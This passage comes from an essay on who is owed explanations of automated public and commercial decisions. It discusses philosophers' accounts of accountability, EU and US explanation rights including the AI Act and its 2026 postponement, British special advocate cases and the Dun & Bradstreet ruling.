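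Lazar's draft, which circulated in 2022, applied the publicity requirement to power in general, with a few exceptions. The version published in 2024 limits it to high-stakes "governing power", which means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. A council that stops benefits is clearly governing, while a restaurant owner choosing a chef is not. Lazar argues that large online platforms also govern, because they enforce copyright law for states and make the rules where no law applies. Whether a bank governs the people it refuses to lend to is less clear, so the argument may not cover every decision that people want explained.

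### Briefing the public's representatives in private

Lazar accepts that the risk that people will use an explanation to beat the system can sometimes override the demand for one. But he says this risk is mainly a reason not to give the explanation to the people affected by the decision. If the explanation is owed to the public, officials can give it to the public's representatives instead.

His example is an army that uses AI against a foreign enemy. Nobody expects the army to explain its decisions to the enemy, but it should explain them to the civilians it protects, because it acts in their name and with their resources. It can do this by briefing their representatives in a secure setting.

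An explanation given in a closed briefing may not be very public. By Lazar's standard, a reasonably competent citizen should be able to judge how officials use their power. After a closed briefing, only the people who attended can do so, and everyone else has to trust what they say.

The best defence of this view is that a community can examine its officials through representatives, just as it makes laws through them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, describes chains in which a civil servant answers to a minister, the minister to parliament and its members to the voters. Those in the middle owe the voters a duty to question the people below them. Waldron contrasts this with the Venetian republic, where the senate scrutinised officials but ordinary people had no right to demand an account of public business.

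A closed committee is a link in a democratic chain if voters know that it exists, which systems it has examined and whether it was satisfied, and can vote its members out. If they know none of this, it is closer to Venice. In either case, voters can judge the committee but not the decisions it examined, so Lazar gives up much of the publicity he began with.

He seems to have noticed that it matters who receives the explanations. In the draft, they would have gone to "those we have entrusted with the oversight" of the armed forces, which could include a security-cleared auditor. The published version specifies democratic representatives.

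The army is also an easy case because the enemy doesn't belong to the public that the army serves. Ana, however, is both a suspect and a citizen. If a council shows its rule only to councillors in private, it withholds the rule from someone who is owed the explanation on Lazar's account.

### Dependence on advice and on experts

Zeynep Pamuk also wants explanations to serve democracy, but she asks which kinds would give citizens any power. She finds that the two methods computer scientists have worked on most do poorly by this standard.

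Somebody refused a residence permit might learn from a counterfactual explanation that she needed more money in the bank. Pamuk accepts that such advice, when it is correct, helps people get what they want. But the applicant has to take it on trust, because she doesn't learn why money matters or whether the procedure is reliable. Several changes might have worked, and somebody else has chosen which one to mention. If enough is at stake, she can hardly ignore the advice. Pamuk imagines parents learning from a child protection system that they must give up alcohol or move house to get their child back. People who follow such advice also come to fit the system's patterns better, which improves its accuracy and makes it harder to reform.

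If Ana learns that she would have kept her benefit by working steadier hours, she might turn down shifts she needs, and the council would have changed how she works without defending its rule. But the pressure comes from the rule, so keeping this information from her would not relieve it and would make her more likely to lose her benefit again.

Pamuk says transparency, the second method, gives people technical detail they can't use and no help in deciding whether it matters. The usual techniques also explain a complicated model by building a simpler one, which may imitate it poorly. Officials often don't understand their own systems, so experts from the companies that built them often have to interpret the information. These experts then decide what counts as bias and how much to tell everyone else, although they are unelected and existing forms of accountability don't cover them. Transparency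 alone also doesn't settle much. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, published a lot of information about a child-welfare tool used there, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased.

Pamuk would instead have officials justify the system as a whole. Those who bought and use it would have to answer for it, and its designers might too. They would do so where people can argue back, such as in legislative inquiries, public consultations and livestreamed hearings, and the press and protesters could add pressure. Their reasons could be partisan. Pamuk doesn't expect everyone to accept these reasons, but thinks people should understand them well enough to dispute them.

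### School grades and student visas

Her most persuasive example is the calculation of British A-level grades in 2020. The calculation combined each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their students, and past exam results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

The counterfactual advice to these students would have been to improve their school grades or their place in the ranking, so the people the system had treated worst would have had to work even harder. A list of variables would have shown that school size made a difference, but not whether it should have. According to Pamuk, the most useful explanation was the government's own account of its aims, which were to limit grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. People could then trace state school students' losses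 to choices made by particular officials. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. The government's account was probably not the only cause, since students could already see that their grades were lower than they had expected.

Pamuk's other main case is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025 of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoking the visas of those it identified. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It at first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal records check. It gave students no evidence, and since it didn't explain how it was using the AI, outsiders couldn't tell how many of the 1,400 the software had picked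 out.

A counterfactual explanation might have told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases. Other students would then have known what not to say, which would have been little improvement. A technical disclosure might have shown that the software gave weight to verses from the Quran, leaving experts to argue about whether this was bias. Pamuk wants the department to disclose things that an American with no technical training could form a view on: how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used to train the system, whether the system affects some nationalities more than others, and how many mistaken revocations it would accept to avoid missing one real sympathiser.

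### Accountability to a standard and to a person

Pamuk borrows a distinction from Waldron that helps to decide who should receive an explanation. In what Waldron calls forensic accountability, a tribunal measures someone's conduct against an existing standard. A corrupt ruler on trial is answering to the law, and it doesn't much matter who the judges are.

In agent accountability, somebody who acts on another person's behalf owes an account to that person, the principal. Waldron's example is an estate agent helping him buy a house. Even if he suspects nothing, Waldron may ask what the agent has been doing, judge it by whatever standards he likes, and find another agent. The agent must do his best to make the account understandable. Waldron thinks officials in a democracy have the same duty towards citizens, because they are conducting the citizens' business.

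Under forensic accountability, the explanation can go to anybody competent to apply the standard. A tribunal or an auditor, for example, can check whether the council counted Ana's income as the law requires. Under agent accountability, the explanation has to reach the principal, because the principal decides what counts as good work. The law sets no limit on how many honest people may lose their rent money so that the council can catch a given amount of fraud. An auditor can count those people, but has no authority to decide for the public what number is acceptable.

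Pamuk thinks forensic accountability is right for systems that only apply existing law to individual cases. She argues that machine learning systems also create new rules about who gets what, so officials should have to defend them as they would a new budget or a change to welfare payments. Ana's council applies existing law on who is entitled to housing benefit, but its decision to treat uneven pay as a warning sign is a new policy that nobody voted for.

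Pamuk classes Lazar's account as forensic, and says the A-level calculation would have passed his tests because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate on any legally protected ground. This is a little unfair to Lazar, who also asks whether officials relied on appropriate evidence. A school's past results are questionable evidence of what one student would have achieved. He also wants officials to put the value judgements behind a system on the public record so that people can object to them, and he describes officials as acting in the public's name, much as Waldron does. Even so, most of his tests concern procedure, and Pamuk is right that a council could follow every procedure and still adopt a rule that most of its residents would think unfair.

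### Public standards for private complaints

Other writers give the public a role without making it the main recipient of explanations. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) argues that organisations should justify their systems to the people they make decisions about. A bank that refuses someone a loan would tell her how its scoring works and why it is suitable, and she could accept or reject this justification. If they disagree, using the bank's standards would make the exercise a formality, while using the customer's would let her block even a good system for any reason. Binns's solution is public reason, which requires the justification to rest on principles that all reasonable people could accept.

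This restricts complaints as well as decisions. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a new scoring system stops doing so. Tenants who lose their advantage can't object, because nobody could expect everyone else to accept religion as a reason for preferring them. Ana would do well under this arrangement because she would hear the council's reasons herself, and her complaint that the rule punishes honest people for working irregular shifts doesn't depend on any controversial belief. Pamuk objects that Binns turns citizens into passive recipients of reasons that ideally reasonable people would accept, when citizens ought to be arguing about what is fair.

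Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, take the standpoint of society, or of a regulator acting for it. They propose that an organisation publish the goals of its system, how it turned those goals into something a computer can measure, how well the system performs, and proof that the system applies the same rules to everyone. Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor would have to disclose, for instance, that it had treated letting in a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad mistakes. Security experts could then object that letting in a terrorist is far worse.

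### When the public is satisfied and one person is not

Suppose Ana's council publishes its aims and error rates, holds hearings and changes the rule on irregular pay, and the residents are satisfied. Ana's file still shows a month's wages twice, and she still has no rent money. Nothing in the public debate would lead her to check that month's figure.

Loi and colleagues consider someone who accepts that a system is justified as a whole but asks why it can't make an exception for her. They answer that an exception for her alone would be unfair, and exceptions for everyone who wanted one would defeat the system's purpose. They imagine a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery but makes an exception when the head physician's son needs it. Borrowing from John Rawls, they argue that the decisions of a well-designed system are just if the organisation applies it consistently,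 even when some of its predictions are wrong.

This is a reasonable answer to a borrower who would have repaid a loan but looked like a bad risk, since nobody could have known. It doesn't answer Ana, because her wages are on record and the council didn't have to predict them. She wants the council to apply its rule to the money she actually earned, not to make an exception for her.

Pamuk can reply that courts should deal with mistakes like Ana's, since she expects them to handle violations of rights alongside political accountability. That fits her view that existing law is the right standard for individual cases. But Ana would need some idea of what went wrong before she could go to court. Pamuk also hopes that system-level justifications will help people whom a system treats alike to find one another and organise. Irregular earners might do this, as the A-level students did, but a typing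 error affects only one household.

Lazar has a better reply for Ana. He counts due process as part of legitimacy, and it requires that a person facing an adverse decision "can see the evidence and reasons that support it, and mount a defence". Citizens checking whether their council behaves legitimately would therefore have to ask whether it shows claimants their files. He also describes his argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's, so he need not deny that Ana has a right of her own. His reply helps less when the council was right to stop someone's benefit, since he thinks people in that position often have no valid complaint.

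Waldron thinks officials can owe an account to citizens "severally as well as jointly", meaning to each citizen as well as to all of them together, so satisfying a majority is not enough. He compares this with a contract, which binds you only if you sign it yourself, however other people vote. Similarly, a government can be answerable to each person for how it treats her rights, even if nobody else is interested.

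But on Waldron's account, officials answer to citizens because they act on the citizens' behalf, and the State Department doesn't act on behalf of foreign students. Lazar's account fits the students better because it covers anyone whose freedom a system restricts, although those people come second to the political community. On Pamuk's account, the students depend heavily on a court or on Americans who object for them. A student who lost her visa by mistake can't vote, and she may have to leave the country before anyone holds a hearing.

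## The view that different recipients are owed different explanations

A public hearing can get rid of a bad rule and a letter can correct one person's file, but either can happen without the other. Some lawyers and philosophers conclude that the council doesn't have to choose between explaining itself to Ana and to an overseer. The official who uses the scoring system, the auditor who tests it, the residents who pay for it and the claimant who loses her rent money all need to know different things, so on this view the council owes each of them a different explanation.

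This view seems to give everyone what they asked for, which is a reason to examine it carefully. Its defenders have to say why the council owes each explanation, because people can demand explanations they aren't owed.

### Individual rights and checks on the whole system

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues in *Binary Governance* (2019) that automated decisions worry people for different reasons. Some fear errors and discrimination, which she calls an instrumental concern. Some object to a machine sorting people as if they were things, a dignitary concern. Others want to know that decisions rest on reasons a society can accept, a justificatory concern. Kaminski thinks no single kind of regulation can address all three.

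To reduce errors and discrimination, somebody has to examine the whole system, preferably while its designers can still change it. Kaminski would do much of this through "collaborative governance", in which the law sets broad goals and companies work out how to meet them, using tools such as audits, codes of conduct and impact assessments. But even if an audit shows that the council's scores are usually right, Ana needs rights of her own, including a right to contest the decision, to be treated as someone with a side of the story.

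Kaminski also thinks each approach makes up for weaknesses in the other. Companies that help write their own rules may bend them, and regulators who work closely with those companies may not object. People who demand explanations can uncover facts that neither would have published. The Amsterdam rulings against Uber, which followed drivers' requests for their own data, are an example.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation &lt; Justification*, agree that the right explanation depends on "who is justifying what to whom", but they give the individual a smaller role. They say an institution is accountable when it must justify its choices to someone with real oversight and enforcement powers. A regulator can have such powers, while a lone customer has little information and even less expertise. Writing mainly about companies, they argue that facts about single decisions won't help people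 understand a system or demand a justification for it. They value individual explanations only as far as these help an institution justify the system.

They are probably right that customers' letters alone won't discipline a large bank. But their test leaves out most of what Ana wants from the council. A letter about the duplicate entry would be worth sending because it would get her rent paid, even if she learned nothing from it about the scoring system.

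### Layers drawn from an impact assessment

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2021), Kaminski and the data protection scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri suggest how one organisation could provide explanations to several recipients. Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data before starting them. The assessment must describe the planned use and its purpose, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the safeguards. Kaminski and Malgieri argue that organisations should use this assessment to produce "multi-layered explanations", covering the system as a whole, its effects on groups and its individual decisions.

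In Ana's case, the system layer would cover the purpose of the scoring, its data and error rates, and who chose the threshold. Auditors and regulators would get the detailed version, and residents would get a summary. The group layer would compare how often the council wrongly stops payments to people with irregular pay and to people with steady pay. It would be most useful to irregular earners and the unions and charities that help them. Ana would learn from the individual layer that a jump in her recorded income in March had pushed her score over the threshold, and how to challenge the decision.

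An assessment written before the system goes live can't include Ana's duplicate entry, because the entry hasn't been made yet. At most, the council can decide in advance that every letter stopping a claim will list the income figures behind it. The method therefore works better for explaining systems than for explaining single decisions.

Any gaps in the assessment also carry over to all the layers. The organisation carries out its own assessment, and the GDPR doesn't require it to publish the result. If nobody at the council thinks to look at irregular earners, the problem will be missing from the auditor's version, the residents' summary and the group results. Kaminski and Malgieri recognise these weaknesses and want outsiders, including affected people, to contribute. Even so, an auditor who works only from the council's assessment is hardly an independent check on it.

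One can test whether a layer has its own justification by removing it. Ana can't spot the duplicate entry without the individual layer, and nobody can judge the scoring rule without the system layer. The group layer is harder to defend as a separate duty, because irregular earners may never have met and none of them can waive an explanation on behalf of the rest. It makes more sense as part of the justification of the system, written so that people like Ana can tell it applies to them.

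### Keeping control and deserving trust

The layers so far leave out the person who uses the system. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) argues that explanations have two purposes and therefore two main recipients. Decision-makers, such as judges, police officers and loan officers, need explanations to keep control of their decisions. Decision-recipients, the people those decisions affect, need them so that their trust is warranted.

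Cheon imagines a doctor whose software reports skin cancer without giving a reason. The software may be more accurate than doctors, but if she doesn't know when to rely on it, she can't really decide whether to accept its answer. It is then hard to see how she can take responsibility for the diagnosis when she talks to her patient.

The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that only the decision-maker needs the explanation. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that her debts are too high for her income. Robbins says she lacks the background knowledge to judge whether this is a good reason to refuse her, so telling her doesn't give anyone meaningful control over the decision. Cheon replies that control isn't the only purpose of explaining, and that an explanation can be necessary for the applicant without being sufficient. A simpler reply is that she may be able to spot a factual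 error without knowing anything about lending, such as a car loan that the bank still counts as debt although she paid it off last year.

Cheon's own argument for giving recipients explanations rests on trust. Following the philosopher Karen Jones, Cheon says that people are trustworthy if they are competent and treat the fact that you are counting on them as a compelling reason to do what you expect. Software can't respond in this way, so Cheon applies the idea to the whole arrangement of software, staff and institutions. Like London, Cheon accepts that people can trust a pill even though nobody knows how it works. But people also expect decisions about themselves to be fair, and an opaque system makes fairness hard to check.

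This is a good argument that somebody must be able to check, but it doesn't show that Ana must be the one to do it. If a sound system of evaluation is enough to warrant her trust in the scores, an auditor could provide one, as regulators do for pills. Cheon even suggests that regulators might demand explicable systems on behalf of citizens.

The case for informing the decision-maker is stronger, because an auditor can't exercise the official's judgement. But no official considered Ana's claim, so the council would have to put somebody in charge of the decision before a better manual could help it meet this duty.

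If officials need explanations, perhaps they have a right to them too. Fritz (2024), in *On the scope of the right to explanation*, questions whether only decision subjects hold the right. An official who must sign letters stopping people's rent money could plausibly hold it as well, since she will have to defend those decisions to claimants and may lose her job over them. If the council didn't explain the decisions to her, she would have her own complaint, which Ana couldn't waive.

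### How the law divides the task

Under European and American law, different people already receive different information. The table includes the EU's AI Act, which regulates some uses of AI as "high-risk". Annex III of the Act lists most of the uses relevant here, including decisions about public benefits, credit and jobs.

| Duty | Recipient | Content | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
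| GDPR Articles 13–14 | Affected person, around the time an organisation obtains her data | Notice of fully automated decisions, their logic and likely consequences | Yes |
| GDPR Article 15 | Affected person, on request | Her data and meaningful information about the logic | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | Affected person | Human intervention and a chance to give her view and contest the decision | Yes |
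| GDPR Article 35 | The organisation itself; the regulator if high risks remain | Assessment of risks and safeguards | Yes |
| AI Act Article 13 | Organisation using the system | Instructions on its accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14 | Staff overseeing the system | Means to understand, override and stop it | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 77 | Authorities protecting fundamental rights | Documents kept under the Act | Yes, but many aren't due yet |
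| AI Act Article 86 | Affected person, on request | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally yes; little practical effect yet |
| US adverse-action notices | Refused credit applicant | The main specific reasons | Yes |

The most disputed question about explanations under the GDPR is what individuals are owed. In *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, Mostowy (2020) describes a duty to explain to authorities and auditors how a system works in general, and reports that scholars disagreed over whether individuals could also demand an explanation of a single decision. The GDPR mentions such an explanation in Recital 71, part of its introduction, but not in Article 22 itself. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the individual's position under Article 15 in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

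American credit law is more direct. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant that it has refused her, and must either give its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, which is what Vredenburgh and Taylor think people often need to know. But if the lender used a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied it, and she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The two duties work well together because she can use the reasons to decide what to check in the report. Ana could have found her duplicate entry this way in an afternoon.

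### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July, postponed many of the AI Act's rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14, will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, so suppliers don't yet have to give the organisations that buy these systems the instructions the Act requires.

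Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made it. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it.

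Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that in practice Article 86 follows the later timetable. It would be odd if a bank had to explain the output of a "high-risk system" sixteen months before the law treated any system on the list as high-risk. A refused borrower could argue that Article 86 refers to the list directly, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to delay the right, but would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

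The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might never have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These rules do not apply to Ana's council because Britain has left the EU, but a claimant in Lyon whose benefit office uses a similar system may have to wait until August 2030 for an explanation.

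Article 77 has a similar gap. Bodies such as equality regulators can now request documents about an AI system from the national authority that enforces the Act, which must get them from the supplier or user where necessary. These bodies also keep any existing powers to ask organisations directly. But much of the documentation for high-risk systems isn't required until the postponed rules apply.

The Omnibus made one part of Kaminski and Malgieri's method easier. Once Article 27 applies, public bodies will have to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them. They can reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This avoids duplicate work, but the second assessment may repeat any omissions in the first.

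The European Commission separately proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, on the same day that it proposed the AI Omnibus. Article 22 now gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have serious effects. The proposal would instead list the circumstances in which organisations may make such decisions. A company could count automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. People would keep the right to human intervention and the right to contest the result. The July regulation did not amend the GDPR, and in October 2026 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described Article 22 in its original form.

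### When the layers compete

Suppose Ana's council can afford either a thorough audit or enough staff to write proper letters and answer claimants' questions. Edwards and Veale, and Gillis and Simons, give good reasons to choose the audit, since one finding about irregular pay could protect thousands of people. Someone defending Ana's personal claim would answer, following Wallace, that helping other people doesn't settle what the council owes her.

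Kaminski accepts that individual rights and systemic governance will sometimes conflict, but having reasons for both doesn't settle which the council should cut. The council could make the audit smaller and still get much of its value, because an auditor can learn a lot from a sample of five hundred files, whereas sending letters to only five hundred claimants leaves everybody else uninformed. It could also make the letters cheaper, because a computer that stops a claim can print the income figures it used. The expensive part is paying somebody to answer the phone, so a council short of money will be tempted to leave the phone number off the letter.

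Cutting one layer can also damage another. A council that bought its scoring system may depend on the supplier for the information it needs to tell Ana the main elements of its decision. If the supplier's instructions are poor, the council's letter will be too. Postponing Article 13 while leaving Article 86 nominally in force would therefore have been awkward even if claimants could have used their Article 86 right at once.

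Secrecy usually restricts what the public and the affected person are told before it restricts what a regulator sees, because an organisation can show a regulator its full records in confidence. Keeping the layers separate at least makes it harder to use one secret to justify withholding everything. Cheon warns that a full explanation of a hiring decision could expose sensitive information about an applicant. That is a good reason not to publish the explanation, but a poor one for withholding it from the applicant. A council that fears fraud may have grounds to hide its threshold from claimants, but hardly to hide Ana's own wages from her.

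Cheon adds that such trade-offs are legitimate only if the people affected accept or consent to them. Taken literally, this would give every claimant a veto, including dishonest ones. It would be more workable for the council to consult claimants before deciding what to keep from them, but agreement among those it consulted wouldn't waive the rights of the others.

### One explanation as an excuse for withholding another

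An organisation that explains itself to several people can try to satisfy one by pointing to what it has given another. A bank might tell a refused customer that independent experts have audited its model, which may reassure her about the model but doesn't show her whether the bank has her debts right. A council might tell its auditor that every claimant gets a letter and few complain, when the letters give claimants no details they could dispute. Gillis and Simons quote the political theorist Craig Borowiak's warning that institutions of accountability can create "veils of legitimacy that mask abuses".

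If the duties are separate, meeting one leaves the other unmet, so neither excuse works. The law partly reflects this. Kaminski and Malgieri treat an impact assessment as one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires, but the article's minimum is human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, so an assessment can't replace them. Article 86 gives way to other EU law only where that law already provides the same right, as *Right to explanation*, a legal blog post about the two laws, points out, so a regulator's inspection wouldn't be enough.

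Organisations can also blame each other. A bank may say that the score came from a credit agency, while the agency says that the bank made the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a score from another company is itself the decision under Article 22 if the lender relies on it decisively, so the agency can't avoid the article by saying that it only calculated the score.

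One gap is harder to close. Most people would want a company to train an official to understand a system's scores and overrule them, as Cheon recommends and Article 14 will require. But the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without real human involvement, so the better the company informs its official, the less it may have to tell the affected person. The fourth Uber driver lost for this reason.

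Article 86 could close the gap, since it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. According to the same blog post, the two laws differ little in scope because almost all AI decisions are automated, but the driver's case suggests that the difference can determine who gets an explanation. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that Article 86 will have a limited effect because it applies only to high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR. In the meantime, when an official has made the final decision, a person can still ask for her data but may not be able to use the GDPR to find out how the score influenced the decision.

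## Whether secrecy can justify telling a court instead of the person

Ana's council can usually both write to her and open its system to an auditor. But if it has a good reason to keep something from her, either someone else hears it in her place or nobody outside the council does.

Judges faced this problem long before automated decisions. The most developed practice comes from British national security cases, in which the government relies on sources it can't reveal to the suspect. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the suspect, but may not freely consult him after seeing it.

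### How the special advocate procedure works

Britain created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal of independent judges, after losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights in 1996. From 2001 it heard appeals from foreign nationals whom the government was detaining without trial as suspected terrorists. In 2005 Parliament replaced that scheme with control orders, which at their strictest came close to house arrest, and courts reviewed those in much the same way. The European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a judgment from February 2009, describes the procedure at SIAC:

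1. The government gives the suspect its "open" case. The special advocate can discuss this with him and his own lawyers.
2. The government gives the "closed" material to the judges and the special advocate. From then on, the advocate may not contact the suspect or his lawyers without the tribunal's permission.
3. In closed hearings, which the suspect and his lawyers can't attend, the advocate argues for releasing more of the material and challenges the rest.
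4. The judges write an open judgment and a closed one. The suspect sees only the open one.

If the government can't release a document, it may be able to release a summary, which lawyers call a gist. Under Court of Appeal guidance in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*, the advocate's job includes considering whether the suspect needs one.

The solicitor-general, one of the government's own law officers, appoints the special advocate. The suspect does not authorise the advocate or learn what the advocate has read. So giving evidence to a special advocate, however loyal and able, does not count as giving it to the suspect, though giving it to the suspect's own lawyer might.

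### What the advocates said about their own work

Special advocates are among the procedure's sharper critics. Nine of the thirteen then serving told a parliamentary committee that the ban on discussing closed material left them a very limited role in closed hearings. Secrets can be protected without such a ban. The legal charity Justice told the European Court that an older Canadian procedure, which people had thought was the model for the British one, let the advocate stay in touch with the person even after reading the secret file.

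In the House of Lords case *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), advocates for three men under control orders told the judges that, without instructions from the men, they could usually test whether evidence was reliable, point out contradictions and suggest innocent interpretations. But they said they couldn't supply an explanation that only the suspect knew. For example, if a secret report says that a man met an extremist on a certain Saturday, an advocate can question the informant's record but wouldn't know that the man was at his sister's wedding.

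They also found it hard to get anything released, and courts upheld the vast majority of the government's objections. They said that courts did not weigh the harm of disclosure against the unfairness of secrecy, and that it made no difference if a document might help the suspect. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, contrasted this with mental health tribunals, which would want to know exactly what harm a disclosure might do to the patient or someone else. She admitted that in an earlier case she had been "far too sanguine" about holding a fair hearing with special advocates.

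In two of the SIAC cases, the advocates decided that taking part in the closed hearing would not be in the suspect's interests. In one, the judges asked why, and an advocate replied that he couldn't say without harming the suspect. The judges thought he was wrong but couldn't compel him, so they asked the government's lawyer to point out anything in the file that might favour the suspect.

### Why an advocate alone was not enough

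The European Court accepted that Britain had compelling reasons for secrecy and that a special advocate could be an important safeguard. But it held that an advocate could not do the job usefully unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. The detainee didn't need the details or the sources. For example, if the government alleged that he had attended a training camp at a named place between certain dates, he could offer an alibi without knowing who had reported him.

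The Court applied this to nine men and found the procedure unfair to four of them. The other five had seen detailed allegations, such as that they had bought particular equipment or met named suspects on particular dates. Two of the four knew only that the government thought they belonged to certain extremist groups. The remaining two had seen evidence about money, including large sums passing through one man's bank account, but the evidence allegedly linking the money to terrorism was secret.

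The cases about money are the most useful for thinking about scores. A person can know the facts on their file without knowing what the decision-maker concludes from them. If the council sent Ana her wage records without comment, she might find the duplicate, or she might not know what to look for.

Four months later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the European ruling to control orders. AF, who was under one of these orders, had seen allegations that he had links with extremists, and had shown that his links with the people named were innocent. Everyone agreed that the open case, the part disclosed to him, was too weak to justify the order. AE, who was also under an order, had read among other things that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree", and could do little except deny it. The House of Lords held that each man must know enough about the allegations to instruct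 his advocate effectively. A hearing would be unfair if the open case consisted only of general assertions and the decision rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material, which the man could not see, however convincing that material was.

Under the rule, the government can keep the material secret if it stops relying on it. The judge then cancels the order if it can't be justified without that material. Baroness Hale observed in the earlier case that authorities in other countries, when pushed, found they could disclose more than they had first thought.

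### When the answer seems obvious

The government's best argument was that disclosure is pointless if the secret evidence is so strong that nothing the suspect said could change the result. Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment, rejected an exception for such cases, although he thought good judges and advocates could apply it without much risk of injustice. He said judges often couldn't be confident that disclosure would make no difference, because reasonable suspicion is a low standard and may rest on an innocent event that someone has misread. He added that the suspect, his family and his friends would resent a decision nobody had explained, and that the public needs to see justice being done rather than take it on trust.

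Lord Hoffmann accepted the result "with very considerable regret", because he thought the European Court was wrong but Britain had to follow it. He agreed that hearing the accused matters, partly because it spares him a sense of injustice, and cited God asking Adam whether he had eaten from the tree, although God already knew the answer. Asking Adam did no harm, but where disclosure would endanger the public, Hoffmann thought a hearing could be fair even if it left the suspect feeling wronged. He also said that evidence that looks conclusive to an experienced tribunal usually isn't refuted.

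This is probably true, but judges learn which evidence withstands challenge mainly from trials in which the accused could answer it. Lord Justice Sedley, who had dissented in the Court of Appeal, called it "seductively easy" to find a case unanswerable after hearing one side. To anyone but Ana, for example, her file shows a claimant whose income jumped in March, and nothing about the evidence looks weak.

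Hoffmann's comparison with Adam also supports Ana's case more than her council's, because showing her the wages on her own file would do about as little harm as God's question to Adam did.

### Where British courts don't require the gist

The Lords required the minimum where the consequences were as severe as those of a control order. Lord Brown said that the minimum did not cover appeals against deportation on national security grounds, which he thought were outside the right to a fair hearing in the European Convention on Human Rights.

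Britain's Supreme Court, which took over from the House of Lords later in 2009, narrowed the rule in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011). Tariq was an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after police arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation. He brought a discrimination claim against the Home Office. The court held, with one judge dissenting, that he had no automatic right to the gist of the secret evidence, largely because his liberty wasn't at stake. The Justice and Security Act 2013 then made closed hearings and special advocates available in many more civil cases involving national security.

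It is reasonable to accept more unfairness when less is at stake, but lower stakes don't change what an advocate can do without instructions, which was the European Court's point. Tariq was no better able than AF to answer an allegation he hadn't heard. In effect, the court in his case was saying that he could more fairly be left to bear the loss than AF could.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

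Commercial secrets need different treatment, because they don't usually protect anybody from the person who wants the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her, by an automated assessment, as unable to afford it.

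Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment to CK. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to say no more than it already had. It lost in October 2019, and the judgment became final, but it still gave CK nothing further. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, and the city refused in January 2020 (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022), saying that the agency had already said enough. CK challenged the refusal, and in February 2022 Vienna's administrative court sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice. That court answered them in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won. At least one other person also had to wait, because the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Austria's Federal Administrative Court, put a similar complaint on hold until the answer came.

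The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and had sent her a score showing that her credit was very good. That score is hard to reconcile with the phone company's view that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was untrue, and asked what use a right to an explanation would be if a company could give a wrong one.

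An expert appointed by that court thought CK needed to see the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. Following that advice would have exposed other people's data as well as the formula.

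### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The Court of Justice, by contrast, found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and why it turned out as it did. It held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to see which of her data it used and how, even if the system is complicated. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

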